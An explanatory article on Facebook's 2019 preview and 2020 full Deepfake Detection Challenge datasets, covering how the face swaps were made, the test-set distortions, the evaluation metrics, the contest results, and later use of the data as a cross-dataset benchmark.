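# The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Datasets of 2019 and 2020

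## What are the DFDC datasets, and what did the 2019 preview contain?

The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) datasets are two collections of short videos, some genuine and some with a swapped face, that Facebook (now Meta) built so that researchers could train and test programs for detecting the fakes. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, October 2019) described the smaller one, which has roughly 5,000 clips featuring 66 people. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, June 2020) described the full version, which has 128,154 clips featuring 960 people. Everyone Facebook filmed was a paid actor who had agreed to have their face altered. The public contest that gave the datasets their name took place between the two papers. Researchers still routinely test new detectors on both datasets, as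 in *AdaForensics* (2026).

### Face swaps, and how programs learn to catch them

A face swap replaces one person's face in a video with another's. The target is the video that receives the new face, and the source is the person whose face is inserted (the preview paper calls this the "swapped" identity). *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes face swaps from expression manipulation, in which a person keeps their own face but it makes someone else's movements. The 2020 DFDC paper uses "deepfake" only for face-swapped videos made with a deep neural network, while the preview paper also includes those made with simpler techniques.

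*Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how many of the deepfakes then circulating online were made. A program finds the target's face in each frame and locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these to rotate and scale the face to a standard position, then crops it. The crop goes into an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds an image from that code. The target and the source (the person whose face will be swapped in) share one encoder but have separate decoders. Because the encoder is shared, the code captures features that don't depend on identity, such as expression, while each decoder learns to draw one person. To swap the faces, the program encodes the target's face and runs the code through the source's decoder, which draws the source's face with the target's expression.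 The program then warps the new face back into place, trims it with a mask and smooths the edges.

Those steps can leave traces, such as a slightly blurry face, mismatched skin colour or a visible seam. Some early detectors looked for one particular flaw. In *Exposing Deep Fakes Using Inconsistent Head Poses*, Yang, Li and Lyu (2018) estimated the direction of a head twice, once from landmarks across the whole face and once from the central ones alone. The two estimates nearly agree in a real face but tend to differ more in a swap, because only the centre of the face is new.

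Most detectors instead use a neural network trained on many videos or frames, each labeled real or fake. Designers adjust the network until its answers match the labels. Because the network learns what to look for from these examples, it needs many of them, and their labels must be certain. Human reviewers make many mistakes. Rössler and colleagues showed still images, half of them fake, to 143 people, mostly computer science students, who judged 71% correctly when the compression was light and 61% when it was heavy. Guessing would give 50%. Expert forensic analysis is more reliable for a single important video, but it cannot keep up with the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day.

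A detector trained on examples can overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training videos, such as particular faces or the seams left by one program, instead of anything that fakes have in common. It then does very well on similar videos and badly on others. Rössler and colleagues trained XceptionNet, an image-classifying network, on their own FaceForensics++ videos. Li and colleagues then measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random real example. The AUC was 99.7% on deepfakes from FaceForensics++ but 72.2% on the DFDC preview. A variant trained only on uncompressed videos got 49.9% on the preview, no better than chance.

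Precision is the share of flagged videos that are fake, and recall is the share of all fakes that the detector flags. Raising one usually lowers the other. A detector that flags only the most obvious cases will rarely flag a real video, but it will miss most fakes.

### What the earlier datasets lacked

By the autumn of 2019 researchers had several collections to train on. The counts below come from Li and colleagues.

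| Dataset | Released | Real videos | Deepfakes | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | Nov 2018 | 49 | 49 | YouTube |
| DF-TIMIT | Dec 2018 | 320 | 640 | VidTIMIT, an existing research database |
| FaceForensics++ (deepfake part) | Jan 2019 | 1,000 | 1,000 | YouTube |
| Google DFD | Sept 2019 | 363 | 3,068 | 28 consenting people |
| DFDC preview | Oct 2019 | 1,131 | 4,113 | 66 paid actors |
| Celeb-DF | Nov 2019 | 590 | 5,639 | YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities |

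The Celeb-DF row shows the dataset after it had grown. The preview paper, from a month earlier, lists it at 1,203 videos. UADFV is tiny even compared with the other datasets in the table, and its clips are about 11 seconds each.

The DFDC team was more concerned about the small number of people in earlier datasets than about the number of videos. In the 2020 paper, Dolhansky and colleagues write that none of these datasets, except possibly FaceForensics++, had even 100 distinct people, so a detector could overfit to those people. They attribute this to scarce footage and to the training time the autoencoder method required, since every new pair of faces needed its own model, which took about a day to train on a single graphics processor. They also objected that most of the datasets used videos of people who had not agreed to appear. The paper wrongly includes DF-TIMIT among the datasets drawn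 from YouTube. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, built it from VidTIMIT recordings, in which volunteers face a camera in a controlled setting and recite short phrases. They chose 16 pairs of people who looked alike and swapped each pair's faces in both directions, at two levels of quality.

### Canton Ferrer and the timeline

The idea for the challenge came out of a meeting in the spring of 2019, as the chief technology officer of Facebook later told it. He was talking with the company's AI Red Team, whose job is to think like an attacker, and found it frustrating that researchers kept publishing ways to make deepfakes while few worked on catching them. Cristian Canton Ferrer led that team. He also managed the DFDC project and is the last author of both papers. (He went on to head responsible AI at Meta, and in June 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced his next post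 in *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025).)

Facebook announced the challenge on 5 September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI (a coalition of companies and civil-society groups) and academics from half a dozen universities, and committed more than $10 million (Facebook, 2019). On 21 October it released the preview to researchers so that they could find problems before the contest began (Facebook, 2019). Canton Ferrer was to co-chair a working session on the preview at a computer-vision conference in Seoul the following week. The contest ran from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020, and Facebook named the winners on 12 June in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

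On the day the contest opened, Canton Ferrer explained in Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) why the DFDC needed a new dataset. Detection research, he argued, depends on datasets that are large, realistic and free to use, and "since that resource didn't exist, we've had to create it from scratch." The table supports him on size, as no earlier dataset came near the 100,000 videos he was announcing. The September announcement had gone a little further, with the complaint that the industry had no great dataset or benchmark at all. That was a judgement of quality, because Rössler and colleagues had offered a public benchmark with a hidden test set since January. One of them, Luisa Verdoliva, joined the DFDC as an adviser in October.

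### How the preview was made

Facebook recruited its actors by crowdsourcing. Each submitted videos of themselves answering a set list of questions, with varied lighting and head angles and any background they liked. Dolhansky and colleagues chose 66 of these actors for the preview and divided them into a training group and a test group before making any swaps. They swapped faces only within each group. Otherwise, a face from the training videos could appear in a test video, and a detector might score well just by recognising the person.

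Within each group, the team paired people who looked alike in skin tone, facial hair, glasses and similar attributes. They trained a model for each pair and used it to put each person's face onto the other's videos.

Two methods produced the swaps, and the paper identifies them only as A and B. The team left them unnamed because a detector in real use has to work without information about the forger's software, and they wanted entrants to work under the same condition. Method B generally produces poorer swaps but resembles other off-the-shelf programs. Method A fails when the face is close to the camera, where its results are blurry and easy to spot.

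Because of that weakness, the team limited swaps by face size. For every video they computed a ratio, dividing the largest dimension of the boxes around the face in a sample of frames by the shorter side of the video. They made swaps only where the ratio was below 0.25, which means a face less than 270 pixels across in an ordinary high-definition video with a shorter side of 1,080 pixels. This excluded selfies and other close-ups, which are very common online. To add more real videos to the training set, the team also included originals with a ratio of up to 0.3. Any training video with a ratio between 0.25 and 0.3 must therefore be real, so face size provides a small clue to the right answer, a side effect that the paper does not discuss.

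The team then cut the first five seconds from each video, because many actors were still setting up their cameras, and took 15-second clips from what remained, usually three where the video ran longer than 50 seconds. Training clips kept their original quality. For each target video in the test set, two of the three clips, picked at random, went through one of these degradations:

- a frame rate of 15 frames per second
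- a resolution a quarter of the original
- heavier compression

The third clip was left unchanged. Social networks routinely degrade uploads in similar ways, and Rössler and colleagues warn that compression and resizing can erase the traces a detector relies on. The training clips were not degraded, so researchers who wanted their detectors to cope with such damage had to add it themselves.

The team counted 4,464 training clips and 780 test clips, for a total of 5,244, but the comparison table in the same paper lists 5,214. The higher number is almost certainly right, since Li and colleagues counted 1,131 real and 4,113 fake videos, which also add up to 5,244. The 2020 paper repeats that total but also lists it as the number of fake videos, which would mean the preview had no real ones. Facebook's own timeline lists 4,000.

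### Weighted precision

About four in five preview clips are fake, whereas nearly every video on a social network is real. Ordinary precision measured on the preview is therefore misleading, because false alarms can only occur on real videos and the preview contains relatively few of them. Dolhansky and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they call weighted precision.

Suppose a test set has *y* real videos for every fake. A detector correctly flags TP of the fakes (true positives) and wrongly flags FP of the real videos (false positives), so its precision is TP/(TP + FP). Now put it to work on a platform that has *x* real videos for every fake. For the same number of fakes there are *x*/*y* times as many real videos. If the detector goes wrong on them at the same rate as before, it raises *x*/*y* times as many false alarms, while the number of fakes it catches stays put. Writing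 α for *x*/*y*, its precision on the platform is

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

Recall is TP/(TP + FN), where FN is the number of fakes the detector missed. It does not change, because the formula does not include real videos. The paper calls wP a very rough approximation. Its assumption about error rates is weak because genuine videos on the internet are far more varied than clips of actors answering questions, and a detector may well misclassify them more often.

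"The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset" suggests that real traffic might contain ten million unaltered videos for every deepfake. The preview has about 0.28 real clips per fake, and dividing ten million by 0.28 gives roughly the 4·10^7 that the paper names as a realistic value for α, the weight on false alarms. The paper sets α to 100 instead, because the preview has too few real clips to support the larger value. Suppose a detector catches 50 fakes in the test set. With no false alarms, its wP is 1 whatever α is. With one false alarm, wP falls to about one in a million if α is 4·10^7, but only to 0.33 if α is 100. A second false alarm at α = 100 lowers it to 0.20, so the score is still jumpy but usable for comparing detectors. The smaller α is less realistic, since at the preview's own ratio it describes a platform with only 28 real videos for every deepfake.

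### The baselines

The team ran three existing detectors as baselines for other researchers. TamperNet is a small network trained to detect low-level image edits, such as pasted objects or added text, and not deepfakes in particular. The other two were versions of XceptionNet trained on FaceForensics videos, one using a crop of the face and the other using the whole frame.

All three detectors classify single frames, so the team used two thresholds to combine the results for each video. The first set how suspicious a frame had to look to be labeled fake. The second set how many of the frames with a visible face had to be labeled fake for the whole video to be labeled fake. The team tuned both thresholds together on the training clips to maximize log(wP), the natural logarithm of weighted precision, which is 0 at best and more negative for worse detectors.

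| Detector | Precision | Recall | log(wP) | False alarms per fake caught, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperNet | 0.833 | 0.033 | −3.044 | 20 |
| XceptionNet, face crop | 0.930 | 0.084 | −2.140 | 7.5 |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 0.784 | 0.268 | −3.352 | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the first. For example, the face-crop detector's precision of 0.930 means 7 false alarms for every 93 fakes caught, or about 0.075 per fake. Multiplying by 100 gives about 7.5 false alarms per fake, so wP is 1/(1 + 7.5), or about 0.117. Its natural logarithm is about −2.14, the value in the table. A detector whose flags were 93% correct on the test clips would thus be wrong in nearly nine out of ten flags on a platform with 28 real videos per fake. At the realistic α of 4·10^7, it would raise about three million false alarms for each deepfake it caught.

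The detectors would also miss most deepfakes. Out of 1,000 like those in the preview, TamperNet would flag 33, the face-crop XceptionNet 84 and the whole-frame version 268. Recall is low partly because the team tuned the thresholds for log(wP), a score that heavily penalizes false alarms. They therefore also measured the score at higher recall. At 50% recall, the face-crop detector's log(wP) drops to −3.012, or about 19 false alarms per deepfake caught with α still at 100, so people checking the flagged videos would mostly see real ones. At 90% recall, its log(wP) drops to −4.081, or about 58 false alarms per deepfake caught, and it loses its lead, with all three detectors scoring almost the same.

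None of these networks had trained on the preview, though, so the figures reflect how poorly the detectors of 2019 handled new material more than how hard the clips are. In *Lightweight Complementary-Cue Fusion for Robust Video Face Forgery Detection* (2026), an XceptionNet trained on the preview reaches an AUC of 0.94 on it. The same network reaches only 0.67 on the full DFDC, although the same company made both datasets from the same pool of actors.

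## How was the full 2020 dataset made?

For the full dataset, Facebook kept filming until it had 48,190 videos of 3,426 paid actors. The videos last 68.8 seconds on average, and Dolhansky and colleagues report a total of 38.4 days of footage, which takes up more than 25 terabytes. Most of the footage is in 1080p because a video's resolution is easier to lower later than to raise.

The actors spoke indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up. The team was concerned about the harm a deepfake can do to private people, whose videos are seldom shot in a studio. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) lists Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond as the filming locations for a closely related collection of 45,186 videos. Nearly all the actors' clips in the contest's hidden test set came from that collection.

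In *KoDF*, Kwon, You and colleagues (2021) complain that the DFDC's actors recorded themselves without guidance, so some clips show a person talking in a completely dark room. For their own Korean deepfake dataset, they inspected every recording and asked people to reshoot the bad ones. A detector on a social network will have to process many videos shot in dark rooms, so a test without them would be too easy. But some of the DFDC's face-swap methods worked badly in the dark and produced crude fakes.

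### One model for every pair

A face-tracking program cropped the face out of every frame, straightened it and resized it to 256 by 256 pixels. The team then made most of the fakes with its Deepfake Autoencoder (DFAE), the kind of autoencoder used to make most deepfakes online.

Suppose the two people are Anna and Ben. The model has one encoder for both of them and a separate decoder for each. In training, Anna's decoder redraws a picture of Anna from the encoder's code. The program measures the difference between the drawing and the original, then adjusts the encoder and decoder slightly to reduce it. It does the same for Ben with his decoder. To swap the faces, the program runs a frame of Anna through the encoder and then through Ben's decoder, which produces Ben's face in Anna's pose and lighting. The same model can also turn a frame of Ben into Anna's face.

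The team's autoencoder differs from a textbook one in two ways. The two decoders share one layer after the code before they separate, and the network enlarges the image with PixelShuffle, a fixed rearrangement that spreads a stack of values at one point over neighbouring pixels. The team built models that produce faces either 128 or 256 pixels across.

Ben's decoder can generate only Ben's face, and only from the codes of the encoder it was trained with, so each new pair of people takes another day of training on a graphics processor (GPU). The team first picked 857 people for the training set. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 857 people make 366,796 pairs, and training a model for each would take one GPU about 1,000 years.

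Instead, the team paired only people who looked alike, as it had for the preview, which also produced better swaps. This reduced the work to 6,683 models and 18 GPU-years. The team had more than 800 GPUs, enough to finish in a little over eight days if all of them ran without a break. Pairing look-alikes also biased the dataset towards easy swaps, whereas a forger targeting a particular person may have to use a poor match.

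Dolhansky and colleagues write that each of the 100,000 training fakes is a unique combination of target and source. Presumably they mean that no video received the same person's face twice. They can hardly mean that each fake used a different pair of people, because autoencoders made more than half of the fakes, and the 6,683 autoencoder models give at most 13,366 such pairs, even when used in both directions.

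### The other four methods

The team added fakes from other software, including some unconvincing ones to represent low-effort forgeries.

The morphable-mask method (MM/NN) produces the face without a neural network. The program finds landmarks on both faces and warps the source's pixels until their landmarks line up with the target's. It copies the eyes and mouth from the original video and adjusts the shading to match the scene's light. Warping works best when the two people already have similar expressions, so for each frame of the target the program picks the source frame with the closest landmarks, its "nearest neighbour". Consecutive frames of the fake can therefore come from widely separated moments in the source's footage, which makes the face visibly jump. The mask also sometimes fits badly. Single frames can still look good enough to fool a detector that judges one frame at a time.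 These clips are not deepfakes by the paper's definition, but the team counted them with the rest.

The remaining three methods use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both.

Neural Talking Heads (NTH) first learns from many people how to turn facial landmark positions into a realistic head, then adapts to a new person from a few pictures. The team took the landmarks from one actor's video and used the network to draw another actor in those positions. NTH had the most consistent quality of the three methods, though it tended to give everybody similar eyes and did poorly in dark scenes.

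FSGAN gives the source's face the target's pose and expression, fills in any missing parts and blends the result into the frame. It works well on heads turned far to one side, but its faces tend to look flat, and the skin tone becomes uneven in low light.

StyleGAN, a network for generating portraits, gave the worst results. The team modified it to generate a face with the source's identity for each frame separately. Nothing in the procedure controlled where the eyes looked, so the gaze wanders and the two eyes can point in different directions. The network also matched the scene's lighting poorly.

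The autoencoder also had weaknesses, mainly with glasses and extreme poses, but it gave good results on the widest range of footage. Dolhansky and colleagues suspect that GAN methods need even lighting, as in a news studio or an interview, and that this may be why most public deepfakes are made with autoencoders.

### Putting the face back

All of these methods produce a small square picture of a face, which the team then had to fit into the original full-size frame. Every method worked better when the faces were well aligned. The team used the triangle formed by the two eyes and the nose to bring each face to a standard position. The networks could then model facial detail instead of correcting for tilt, and the finished face had less of the frame-to-frame trembling that often reveals a deepfake.

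The team then made a mask marking the part of the picture to keep. It included the forehead, whereas many off-the-shelf programs end the mask at the eyebrows, which can leave the target's own eyebrows showing beside the new ones. To hide the join, the team used Poisson blending, which adjusts a pasted patch so that its colours run smoothly into the surroundings. They blended only a narrow band along the edge of the mask, because blending the whole face tended to produce an average of the two people.

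A random selection of videos also went through a sharpening filter, which made the faces look much better with almost no extra processing. Finally, the team used a program called TTS Skins to convert the voice in some clips, chosen regardless of whether the face was fake. A converted voice did not count as a deepfake in the contest, so a clip with a real face and a converted voice is labeled real.

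Dolhansky and colleagues count eight methods: two sizes of autoencoder, MM/NN, NTH, FSGAN, StyleGAN, sharpening and voice conversion. These include only five distinct face-swap techniques. Researchers cannot easily study them one by one because, as *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?* (2025) notes, the dataset has no explicit labels for the type of manipulation.

Processing of this kind can leave traces unrelated to faces. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, tested for one such trace by scoring videos on file size alone, treating larger files as more likely to be fake. This score reached an AUC of 70.13% on the dataset of the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, a newer contest, and 66.34% on FakeAVCeleb, a dataset from 2021. On a sample of the DFDC it reached 49.97%, no better than guessing. File size therefore doesn't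 help identify fakes in the full DFDC, although face size helps slightly in the preview's training clips.

### How 3,426 actors became 960

The team selected ten-second clips from the output of all the models, balancing gender and appearance across the sets. As in the preview dataset, nobody appears in more than one set.

| Set | Clips | Fakes | People | Face-swap methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 100,000 | 486 | DFAE, MM/NN, NTH, FSGAN |
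| Public test set (released as the validation set) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 214 | the same four and StyleGAN |
| Private test set, actors' half (released as the test set) | 5,000 | 2,500 | 260 | the same four |
| Total | 128,154 | 104,500 | 960 | five |

The private test set had another 5,000 clips, which the team found on the internet and did not include in the release. Facebook also added difficult material to the private set, such as make-up tutorials and paintings.

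StyleGAN appears only in the public test set, so the released test set contains no face-swap method that is missing from the training clips. The released set does include unfamiliar people and new kinds of damage, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector can handle unfamiliar face-swap methods.

The dataset has 960 people in it. The other actors were filmed but left out for lack of time and computing power. Many researchers nevertheless give the number as 3,426, an easy mistake to make because the paper's abstract describes "over 100,000 total clips sourced from 3,426 paid actors". In November 2026 Astrid and Foteinopoulou wrote that the DFDC has 3,426 identities, and *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) gives the same figure for the number of actors in the clips. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) mistakenly treats all 128,154 clips as fakes, although 23,654 are real.

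Even Meta AI's own download page, *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020), gives a different total from the paper's, at 124,000 videos. The page probably omits the 4,000 validation clips, since the training and final test clips add up to 124,154.

### Damage and decoys in the test sets

The team did not change the training clips but altered about 79% of the clips in the public test set and in the actors' half of the private test set. It used two kinds of alteration, augmenters and distractors.

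About 70% of the clips have an augmenter, an effect that changes the video itself. The team blurred clips, rotated them, flipped them left to right, added noise, removed the sound, converted them to grayscale, or changed their brightness, contrast, frame rate, resolution or compression. They set the strength of each effect at random.

About 30% of clips have distractors, which are overlaid on the picture. Some are text, dots or shapes that drift or jump across the screen. Others are images, including the faces of other people from the dataset, which could lead a detector to examine the wrong face. Two are filters familiar from social media, a dog mask and a crown of flowers. If the team chose augmenters and distractors independently, 21% of clips (0.3 × 0.7) would have neither, which agrees with the 79% that have at least one.

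One distractor was meant to catch detectors that had overfit to YouTube data, which the contest rules did not allow. The team took the logos of YouTube channels that publish deepfakes and put them on some real clips but no fake ones. A detector that had learned to link those logos with fakes would wrongly label these clips as fake.

The public test set had only the text, shape and face distractors, and no grey clips. Entrants who tuned their detectors using the public leaderboard therefore got no feedback on the dog mask, the flower crown or the logos.

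### Three generations and a rival

Dolhansky and colleagues borrowed from Li and colleagues a division of earlier datasets into two generations, and added a third for their own.

| Generation | Videos | Frames | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | under 1,000 | under 1 million | UADFV, DF-TIMIT, FaceForensics++ |
| Second | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 million | Google DFD, Celeb-DF, DFDC preview |
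| Third | tens of thousands or more | tens of millions | DeeperForensics-1.0, full DFDC |

Third-generation datasets should also look better and have the agreement of the people in them. The scheme is loose, since FaceForensics++ is in the first generation although the paper lists it at 5,000 videos. The pandemic delayed a large study the team had planned of how convincing the DFDC's fakes look to people, so the paper has no measurement to support the claim of better quality. A later survey, *Deepfake Detection* (2022), keeps the three generations but drops the condition about agreement, and puts datasets such as KoDF and WildDeepfake in the third.

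DeeperForensics-1.0 was the DFDC's closest rival. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) describe its 60,000 videos, of which 50,000 are real recordings of 100 paid actors and 10,000 are fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues compare the two datasets at length and always favor their own, the DFDC. Some of their objections to DeeperForensics-1.0 are easy to check against the paper by Jiang, Li and colleagues.

The strongest point concerns the number of fakes. Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 face swaps and produced the other 9,000 fakes by distorting copies of them, for example with blur or noise. The DFDC team did not count a distorted copy as a new fake, and by that rule the DFDC has 104,500 fakes and Jiang and colleagues' dataset has 1,000. Dolhansky and colleagues are also right that all 1,000 were made with a single new method that nobody had used for public deepfakes. The actors had agreed to the use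 of their faces, but the videos into which those faces were swapped came from YouTube.

Their criticism of studio footage is only partly fair. Jiang and colleagues filmed their actors in a studio, with seven cameras and nine lighting set-ups, to capture each face from many angles and in many kinds of light. The real recordings all come from the studio, but the fakes show the varied backgrounds of the YouTube videos.

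The rival team, Jiang and colleagues, compared realism by showing 100 people, most of them computer-vision specialists, 30 clips from each of seven datasets and asking whether they looked real. Viewers agreed that the clips looked real in 64.1% of ratings for DeeperForensics, 61.0% for Celeb-DF and 23.0% for the DFDC preview. These figures also come from the makers of the winning dataset, and they do not cover the full DFDC, which Dolhansky and colleagues had not yet released in its final form. They suggest why Dolhansky and colleagues argued that a very large dataset with a wide range of quality is more useful than a small one tuned by hand.

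### Larger datasets since 2020

In June 2020, Dolhansky and colleagues called the DFDC by far the largest public face-swap dataset. Nine months later, Kwon and colleagues released KoDF, which has 237,942 clips, 175,776 of them fake. But some fakes in KoDF change a person's expression or lip movements instead of swapping the face, and the dataset has only 403 people, fewer than half as many as the DFDC.

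DF-Platter (2023) surpassed the DFDC in size with face swaps alone. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) lists DF-Platter at 265,756 videos, while the Celeb-DF++ paper (Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 764 real videos and 132,496 fakes. The first figure equals the number of real videos plus twice the number of fakes. Even the lower count exceeds the DFDC's 104,500 fakes.

Cai and colleagues' own dataset is about sixteen times the size of the DFDC, with 2,051,154 clips of 7,109 people. It contains a different kind of forgery. A language model changes a few words of what someone said, a speech program produces the new words in that person's voice, and a third program redraws the lips to match. The face is still the speaker's own, and most of each altered clip is genuine.

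## How well did detectors do, and how is the data used now?

The contest ranked detectors by log loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over all clips, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. If a detector rates a clip 90% likely to be fake, the loss for that clip is 0.105 if it is fake and 2.303 if it is real, because *p* is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A detector that always answers 50% has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.693.

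A detector that judges nine clips out of ten correctly has a log loss of 0.325 if it gives each answer a probability of 90%. If it gives each answer 99%, its log loss rises to 0.470, because the loss on the one misjudged clip rises to 4.605. With only eight out of ten correct at 99%, the log loss is 0.929, which is worse than the detector would have scored by giving every clip a probability of 50%.

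AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the clips. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two real clips score 0.7 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fake and a real clip, so the AUC is 75%. Halving all four scores changes the log loss but leaves the AUC at 75%. A detector that ranks clips fairly well but gives scores much too close to 0 or 1 can therefore have a decent AUC and a terrible log loss.

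Dolhansky and colleagues chose log loss over their own weighted precision metric for the ranking, because weighted precision is noisy and they only needed to order the entries.

### The contest

Facebook counted 2,114 entrants, who submitted 35,109 models and competed for $1 million in prizes. During the contest, a public leaderboard on the website Kaggle showed how the models did on 4,000 clips of actors. Each team could enter two models for the final ranking. Facebook ran these in April and May 2020 on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen, half of them from the internet. Each model had 90 hours on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor, to process all the clips, or about 32 seconds per clip. Most needed less than 10 hours. Facebook's own researchers took part but could not win a prize, and run-time problems kept their final entry off the leaderboard.

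About 40% of the submissions had a log loss above 0.69, so they did worse than a program that always answers 50%. The five winners did much better overall:

| Team | Place on public leaderboard | Log loss, all hidden clips | Actors' videos | Internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
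| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

The overall score is close to the average of two very different results, one on new videos of actors and one on internet videos. The winners' predictions on the actor videos were confident and usually right. On the internet videos, Seferbekov's log loss of 0.6605 was barely better than the 0.693 for always answering 50%, and NTechLab's 0.7039 was worse.

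Facebook said the change in rankings showed how hard it is to generalise to unfamiliar videos. The change was real but smaller than it looks, because even 37th place was in the top 2% of the public leaderboard, and tenth place in the final scores was only 0.024 behind first. Dolhansky and colleagues found that, across all submissions, those with good public scores tended to have good hidden scores too. The public leaderboard had no internet videos, so it could hardly have ranked the best entries by how well they handled such videos.

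### Does training on the DFDC carry over?

Dolhansky and colleagues argue that training on DFDC helps models detect deepfakes found online. On the internet videos alone, the best models had an AUC of 0.734 and an average precision of 0.753. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and guessing would give about 0.5 here because half the clips are fake. These figures are compatible with the poor log loss, because the models ranked unfamiliar videos better than chance but gave probabilities that were far too close to 0 or 1. Facebook reports that the winners trained their networks only on DFDC clips after general pretraining on images, so other deepfake collections cannot explain the result.

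The usefulness of that ranking depends on how many fakes the detector has to catch. When Seferbekov's model was set to catch only 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. With 2,500 fakes and 2,500 real clips, that is about 250 fakes and five false alarms. When it was set to catch 90% of the fakes, only 54% of the clips it flagged were fake, which works out at roughly 1,900 false alarms, or three-quarters of all the real clips. An expert could use such a model to pick out some blatant fakes, but a low score would be weak evidence that a video is genuine.

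The paper also argues from a correlation that doing well on the DFDC translates into doing well on real deepfakes. Dolhansky and colleagues plotted the submissions' scores on the actors' videos against their scores on the internet videos, and the two rise together. But many submissions were no better than random, and a plot that mixes detectors that don't work with ones that do will slope upwards almost regardless of how the working ones compare. Among the five winners, the relationship nearly reverses. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the actors and the worst on the internet, while Seferbekov came fourth on the actors and first on the internet. Selection explains some of this, because an entry that was weaker on both halves would not have reached the top five. The plots still support the modest claim that a detector that has learned nothing from the DFDC will probably fail elsewhere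 too, but they are poor grounds for choosing between two good detectors.

### The 65% figure

Facebook announced that the winning model had an accuracy of 65.18% on the hidden clips, while the best model on the public clips reached 82.56%. Two weeks later, Meta AI's dataset page listed the same two numbers as average precision, which is a different measure.

The 65.18% figure appears to be the winner's log loss converted back into a probability, so it is almost certainly neither of those measures. The log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers, and always answering 50% would score 50%. The public figure of 82.56% converts to a log loss of about 0.192, which is in line with what the winners scored on the hidden videos of actors.

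Log loss is an average over all clips, and each misjudged clip scores at least 0.693. The winner's log loss of 0.1983 on the actors' videos therefore means that it misjudged at most 29% of them, and probably far fewer. Facebook's statement that no entrant reached 70% accuracy probably comes from the same calculation. That 70% figure is not comparable with the accuracy of human viewers or later detectors.

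### What the winners had in common

According to Facebook, all five winners used EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks, already trained on general images. Most chose a large version, B7. However, the 2020 paper mentions only a different network, Xception, for the second-placed team. The teams differed mainly in how many networks they used and how they combined their outputs. The Medics used seven networks, three of which analysed several frames together to detect movement.

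Many teams also hid parts of the faces during training. A network trained only on whole faces may rely on one feature, such as the mouth, and miss a new forgery that reproduces that feature well. Seferbekov removed structured parts of the face, while WM used a method that finds the regions the network depends on most and enlarges or removes them. NTechLab used mixup, which blends two training images and trains the network to predict the proportions of the blend instead of a plain "real" or "fake".

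None of the top entries used traditional forensic techniques, such as looking for the noise pattern that a particular camera sensor leaves in its pictures. Facebook suggested that these techniques might not help with this task, or that few entrants knew them, but the contest results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The entrants' training also affected which kinds of damage their detectors could handle. Flipped, blurred and rotated clips were among the easiest, probably because people routinely alter training images in those ways. Clips with added noise or with other people's faces drifting across the screen were among the hardest. Dolhansky and colleagues were surprised that the flower crown was the hardest overlay. It covers only part of the forehead, while the dog mask, which was one of the easier overlays, covers the nose and mouth. The crown may hide a seam that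 detectors could otherwise find at the upper edge of the swapped face.

After the contest, teams from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich attacked the winning models and found ways to make them flag real videos and miss fakes. Facebook said detection remained "very much an unsolved problem" and suggested that researchers also look at a video's context and origin.

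### A test for detectors trained elsewhere

Facebook built the DFDC mainly for training detectors, but researchers now often use it to test them. In the standard cross-dataset test, they train a detector on FaceForensics++ and then test it on other datasets, including the DFDC, without using the DFDC's own training clips. Many papers also report results on the preview dataset in a separate column, usually headed DFDCP.

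*Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take 32 evenly spaced frames from each video, find the largest face in each, straighten it, crop it with a margin and shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels. The detector scores each frame, and the video's score is the average. Averaging evens out mistakes on single frames, so video-level AUCs tend to be a few points higher than frame-level ones and the two aren't directly comparable.

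The comparison table in the same paper gives a rough idea of how often researchers use the DFDC for this test. Of the 18 earlier detectors it lists, published between 2021 and 2025, 16 have a score for the DFDC, all 18 for Celeb-DF v2 (the enlarged version of Celeb-DF), and 10 for Google's dataset. The sample is small, and Yermakov and colleagues picked it for their own purposes, but it fits the impression of Kwon and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that researchers had used FaceForensics++ and the DFDC more than the other datasets. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes software for comparing detectors that includes both the DFDC and the preview among its eight deepfake datasets, though the paper's own experiments use neither.

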